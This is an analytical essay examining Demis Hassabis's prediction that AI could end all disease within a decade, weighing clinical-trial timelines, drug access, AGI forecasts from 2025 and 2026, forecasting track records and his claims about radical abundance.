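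The objection that trials take too long is therefore very strong for some diseases and fairly weak for others. A powerful drug for an aggressive blood cancer could get through in three years under existing rules. A drug to prevent dementia couldn't, because researchers would have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who became ill. Companies also invest more in diseases with quick trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early measurements, attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours, where it does so about half the time. If AI makes drug design cheap and trials stay slow, companies will have even more reason to choose those diseases.

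### The word "all"

Ageing, if it counts as a disease, is the extreme case of a slow one. To show that a drug lengthens life, researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. Studying monkeys instead would hardly be easier. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up lifespan measurements in primates. The prediction would be easier to fulfil if "all disease" excluded ageing, but age is the largest risk factor for most cancers, heart disease and dementia, and a person cured of one of these at eighty is still at high risk of the others.

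Infections are also difficult to eliminate because pathogens evolve. Tu began her search because the malaria parasite had become resistant to older drugs, and in parts of Asia and Africa it is now becoming resistant to artemisinin. New diseases will also keep crossing from animals to people. Better AI should make the response much faster, but researchers cannot develop a cure for a disease that does not yet exist.

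Diseases can persist long after medicine has found a way to prevent or cure them, as hepatitis C has. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it took them 184 years from Jenner's vaccine. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Both the vaccine and the antibiotics are simple and cheap.

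Trefethen was most optimistic about small molecules, the kind of drug that comes in a pill, because they are cheap to make. He worried more about whether antibodies, gene editing and organ transplants could ever reach everyone who needs them. The first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, approved in 2023, shows why. Doctors remove a patient's stem cells, send them away for editing, and give the patient chemotherapy before putting them back. The treatment's US list price is $2.2 million, and most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa.

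Rare diseases together affect about 5% of the population, according to Dattani, but each has so few patients that researchers have collected little data on it. She thought AI could do especially well with these diseases once the data existed, because many of them have a single cause. Getting that data would require sequencing patients' full genomes, since ordinary consumer tests read only a small fraction of the genome and miss most rare mutations.

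If the forecast promises only cures and leaves delivery to governments, price and distribution are no longer objections to it, but ageing, drug resistance and infections that haven't appeared yet still are.

Trefethen thought the two sides started from different views of science. Many of his friends in San Francisco think that discovery is limited mainly by the number of brilliant people working on it. In their view, if AI can supply hundreds of millions of such minds, they could work out the smallest set of experiments needed to understand the body, and within a few years a visitor to a medical booth might leave with seven daily pills that prevent illness. People who have worked in drug development are more likely to start from "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). Computer chips have become steadily cheaper, while new drugs have become harder and more expensive to develop, despite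 great improvements in the tools. The two sides disagree mainly about whether far more capable AI would break that pattern, and past trends can't settle the question.

### The argument in 2026

Reid (2026) replied to Hassabis after spending years doing a version of what he proposes. *We've promised to cure all disease for decades* describes the Regeneron Genetics Center, which the American drug company Regeneron set up to find drug targets by sequencing people's genes on a huge scale. The Center was the first organisation to sequence a million exomes, the parts of the genome that code for proteins, and by May 2026 it was approaching three million. Reid calls it "an unqualified success" and credits it with more than forty new targets and drug programmes.

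Forty is impressive for one company, but it is a sobering number compared with "all disease", given that the centre opened in 2014. The essay's original title, *Only a Constellation of Stars*, echoes Bill Clinton, who said in 2000, when announcing the first draft of the human genome, that future generations might know cancer only as a constellation. Three years later the head of America's National Cancer Institute set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Cancer death rates in the United States have fallen by about a third since 1991, so the research was worth doing even though the promises were badly wrong. Their failure is a reason to distrust dates like Hassabis's, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself, because neither Clinton nor the institute had it.

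Most of the year's public argument was about Amodei. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, he conceded in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. He also wrote that saying AI would cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring". Three months later, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

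Amodei's prediction came about a year and a half after Hassabis's and is narrower, since it names four groups of diseases. Hassabis was talking about tools for designing drugs, whereas Amodei, as The Argument explains, is counting on models that train better models until one is capable enough to solve everything. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), his 2024 essay on the subject made the timeline conditional on such powerful AI arriving and set a different goal for each disease. His sentence in the video omits both the condition and the separate goals.

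Dario Amodei's promise in an IPO pitch that AI will eliminate cancer drew a scathing reaction. Doctors accepted that AI might help against cancer and Alzheimer's but said that trials take too long for a complete cure within ten years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). The virologist Angela Rasmussen posted, "We can test for every disease on earth with a single drop of blood", a reference to the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Marcus (2026), who collected her post and others in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called the claim about mental illness "absolute fantasy". The Theranos comparison is unfair in one important way. Amodei was making a prediction, although to people he wanted to buy shares, whereas Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, lied about a machine that she said already worked.

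The critics generally think AI can help medicine. Teslo expects it to design better drugs. The physician Emilia Javorsky, whom the Center for Humane Technology interviewed about promises by Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, believes it could be revolutionary if people build it the right way. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with the cardiologist Eric Topol, who considers himself a Hassabis "superfan". Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

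*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister and an epidemiologist by training, responded to Amodei by saying that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. "Impossible" is a strong word, since doctors can already cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemias, and will very likely be able to cure more cancers by 2036. But Amodei's forecast requires cures for nearly all cancers, along with a way to stop Alzheimer's that would have to enter trials within the next few years.

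## The forecasts of AGI and "radical abundance"

Hassabis expects AI to become far more capable than anything drug companies use today. In April 2025, he told Pelley that AGI was five to ten years away and that AI could lead to "radical abundance", a world without scarcity. If AGI comes early enough, it might remove some of the obstacles in medicine within the decade he gave for ending disease.

### When he expects AGI

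AI companies define AGI in different ways. Hassabis says it must have the full range of human abilities. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), a Time interview from the month of the broadcast, he complained that others had weakened the definition, sometimes to raise money. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s.

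Hardly any human could pass that test, so Hassabis's AGI has to match the best scientists in history rather than an ordinary person. The test would also be awkward to run because today's models were trained on many explanations of relativity. Someone would have to train a new one only on text from before Einstein's work.

In June 2025 Hassabis told Wired that DeepMind was "dead on track" to possibly reach AGI in five to ten years, according to Burleigh's *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (2025). *AGI Will Make Us Nicer*, a commentator's summary published by The Digital Speaker, gives his estimate as a 50% chance within a decade. If that second-hand figure is right and ending disease requires AGI, his estimate implies at most a 50% chance of ending disease by 2035, even if clinical trials took no time.

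His forecasts became more definite in 2026. In April he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He added that current systems still needed to keep learning after training, plan further ahead, remember better and stop failing elementary questions when someone rewords them. In a Stanford conversation published in June (McDowell, 2026), he predicted AGI in 2030, give or take a year. By August, Nolan reported, he was telling staff that AGI was close.

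In October Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) interprets this as 2028 or 2029. He also said he kept moving his expected date closer, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

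Hassabis has kept his AGI forecast close to a fixed year, around 2030. He told the April podcast that his view hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years. A fixed year can be checked, whereas someone who predicts AGI in "five to ten years" every year moves the date back each time and can never be wrong. Hassabis did use that phrase throughout 2025, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims, saying AGI could be here* shows him using it again alongside a remark he made to the Guardian that summer.

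That slightly overstates how consistent he has been. A range running to 2035 extends well beyond 2030 plus or minus a year, and the October forecast ends before 2030 begins. Between April 2025 and October 2026, the middle of his range moved three and a half years earlier, from late 2032 to the spring of 2029.

### Solving problems and posing them

Hassabis said on 60 Minutes that AI systems couldn't yet come up with a question, conjecture or hypothesis that nobody had thought of before, and that they were still something like "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there", according to CBS News. He expected this to change in five to ten years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO says AI could end all diseases*.

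Computers had already been producing new conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures in graph theory, some of which mathematicians later proved. Hassabis was talking about modern AI systems, though, and he told Perrigo that he meant a conjecture worth working on. In the same answer he said he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each.

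He seems to have been right about that. In September 2026, less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Few people had expected this, as Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for an achievement of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and Gary Marcus had called one forecast of this progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

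People had posed all of these questions and had already decided they were worth answering. The 2026 results therefore closely fit Hassabis's distinction between solving conjectures and posing them.

The line is blurrier than he made it sound. To prove a hard theorem, a mathematician usually has to guess a series of smaller, new statements and then prove them. A system that has solved hundreds of open problems has almost certainly done a lot of this. Choosing a question that other mathematicians will want to spend years on is a further step. Even if AI can already do it, the evidence will come slowly, because mathematicians need time to find out whether a conjecture is interesting.

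Some evidence suggests that AI is still much weaker at open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of medicine also lacks answers that are easy to check. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but the only conclusive way to test a hypothesis about what causes Alzheimer's is to treat people and see if they get better.

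### How other AI forecasts have fared

Todd scored eighteen months of predictions about AI and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Developments they predicted would take six months generally took six to eighteen.

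If the same held for Hassabis, his two to three years for AGI would become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035, and his decade for ending disease would become ten to thirty years. This applies a rule about short forecasts to much longer ones, but it suggests treating his AGI dates as somewhat early rather than absurd.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it, found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on one cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd's biggest misses came later. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September.

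Most of these predictions were about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Ending disease would require changes in hospitals, laboratories and government agencies, so fast progress on tests is a poor guide to how soon it might happen.

### How cheap energy would lead to abundance

Hassabis used the phrase "radical abundance" in a 2022 interview with Perrigo, well before his 60 Minutes appearance. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had already made it the title of a 2013 book. Drexler expected abundance to come from machines that assemble products with atomic precision. Hassabis may have taken the phrase from him, but he expects abundance to come from AI.

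Hassabis starts with what he calls "root-node problems", a few basic problems whose solutions would make many others easier. He told Wired that these included curing diseases, extending healthy life and finding new sources of energy. The economic part of his argument depends mostly on energy. He told Perrigo that energy should cost "basically zero" if AI helps scientists develop fusion power, much better batteries or new superconductors. Countries short of water could then desalinate seawater, and rocket companies could make fuel by splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. Cheap spaceflight would let people mine asteroids, although he said the infrastructure would take decades to build.

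Hassabis told Wired that if everything went well, people would begin to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he told the Guardian the coming change would be like the Industrial Revolution, but "10 times bigger" and perhaps ten times faster. At Stanford he multiplied the two figures to get a hundred, which describes the pace of the change rather than its size.

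Cheap energy would do less to make everything else cheap than Hassabis suggests. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth around 30 cents, while the water costs roughly 50 cents to a dollar to produce. Free electricity would lower the price by perhaps a third to a half, but the plant and the pipes would still cost money. Rocket fuel is less than 1% of the price of a launch, so getting it from seawater would hardly make spaceflight cheaper. Fusion power wouldn't be free either. Solar power costs money even though sunlight is free, because people have to make and install the panels.

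Hassabis's argument would be stronger if it relied more on automating labour. If AGI could design factories and run the robots that built them, construction costs could fall, and with them the prices of nearly all manufactured goods. This would take longer than a scientific breakthrough because the existing economy would have to produce the first robots and factories.

### Who would gain, and what could go wrong

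Perrigo objected that somebody would still own the asteroid mines, and that spreading the wealth would seem to need a political revolution. Hassabis replied that he hadn't spent much time on the question, "although probably I increasingly should", and that top economists should be thinking about it. A year later at Stanford, he said the gains had to reach everyone and that society needed concrete answers now, but he still didn't propose a way to share the gains.

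He has a more definite plan for medicine. Isomorphic would earn money from drugs for diseases that affect rich countries, and once drugs were cheap enough to develop, it would also find cures for diseases that affect poorer countries without needing a return. He told the Stanford audience that the cost of developing a drug might fall from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or even single millions. As in his answer to Pelley, the billions include the cost of clinical trials, which faster discovery doesn't reduce. The plan looks more realistic for infections, where trials can be short. AlphaFold has already helped a little there. DeepMind worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in Switzerland, whose partners could start from predicted protein structures instead of spending years measuring them.

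Hassabis expects AI to create better jobs over the next few years and make workers "a little bit superhuman", as he told Wired, and he thinks people will still want human nurses. But an AGI that matches every human cognitive ability could do most of the new jobs too, which Hassabis more or less accepts. He told Perrigo that after AGI the questions would be how to distribute the gains and how people would find meaning. Perrigo pointed out that workers' ability to withhold their labour had helped to win democracy, and asked what would happen when they lost it. "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better, I don't know," Hassabis said.

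Some goods would stay scarce however cheap energy became, and Perrigo gave land as an example. Hassabis answered that people would no longer be fighting over limited resources, which he considers a major source of conflict and inequality, but he admitted that they would probably still want power. In medicine, donated organs and patients willing to join a trial would also stay scarce.

On 60 Minutes, Hassabis named three dangers: misuse, loss of control, and competition that leads companies to neglect safety. The risk of misuse is tied to his hopes for medicine, because a system that finds cures could also find toxins. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested this by changing their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made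 none of them. Hassabis wants to give good scientists access to such tools while keeping them from dangerous people, which he called "a really hard conundrum".

Hassabis proposes to prevent loss of control by giving AI systems values and limits, "much in the way that you would teach a child". He doesn't claim to know whether this will work. He told Perrigo that leading experts disagreed so strongly about the danger that nobody could yet quantify it.

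Competition makes both problems harder. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he said countries seemed to find it very difficult to agree on rules. He was speaking two months before the broadcast, at a summit in Paris where Britain and the United States refused to sign a joint statement. At Stanford he called the race a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that takes extra time over safety loses ground to one that doesn't. He wants light regulation that can change quickly, with advice from the leading laboratories. This would give those laboratories, one of which he ran until August, a say in rules meant to restrain them, though they also know the technology best.

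### Does ending disease need AGI?

Hassabis has given two different answers about whether curing disease depends on AGI. At Stanford he said he would have preferred scientists to build AGI slowly in a shared research centre, like the physics laboratory CERN, even if it took ten years longer. Meanwhile, more specialised systems like AlphaFold could have been "curing diseases". He also said in 2024 that drug research didn't have to wait for AGI. But when Perrigo asked him for the best outcome of AGI, he began with "potentially curing maybe all diseases", which he placed ten or more years away. He seems to think that specialised systems can cure many diseases and that AGI would help with the rest.

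If AGI arrived in October 2028, the earliest date in Hassabis's latest range, and designed a perfect drug that same day, the drug would still need a year of animal tests and seven and a half years of trials and review. It would be ready in April 2037, two years after the forecast's deadline. If it moved as fast as the leukaemia drug imatinib did, it would be ready by late 2032. For most diseases, then, AGI could fulfil the forecast only by making trials much shorter or by finding new uses for drugs that doctors already prescribe.

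Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They use curing disease as an example. In their account, many people in AI assume that superintelligence will remove obstacles such as clinical trials, while their opponents only point out that these obstacles exist. Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to make trials faster, such as testing drugs in computer simulations or redesigning regulatory agencies.

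Their essay announces a new research organisation and offers no new evidence about medicine. Todd's figures partly support them, since even very rapid progress in AI has not yet had much effect on economic output. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined annual revenue by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year, so some organisations are evidently changing fast. Those organisations could buy AI without a regulator's permission, though, which a company needs before it can sell a new drug.

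Hassabis and Kapoor's group agree that AI can speed up drug discovery, but they disagree about how much a more capable AI would change the later stages. AGI could recruit patients faster and handle the paperwork, but it couldn't make a slow disease progress faster. Trials for such a disease would still take years unless regulators accepted early measurements or simulations instead. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he was "a little bit astounded" by how sceptical economists were about the effects of AI. He also conceded that the industry had too few successes like AlphaFold and had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".
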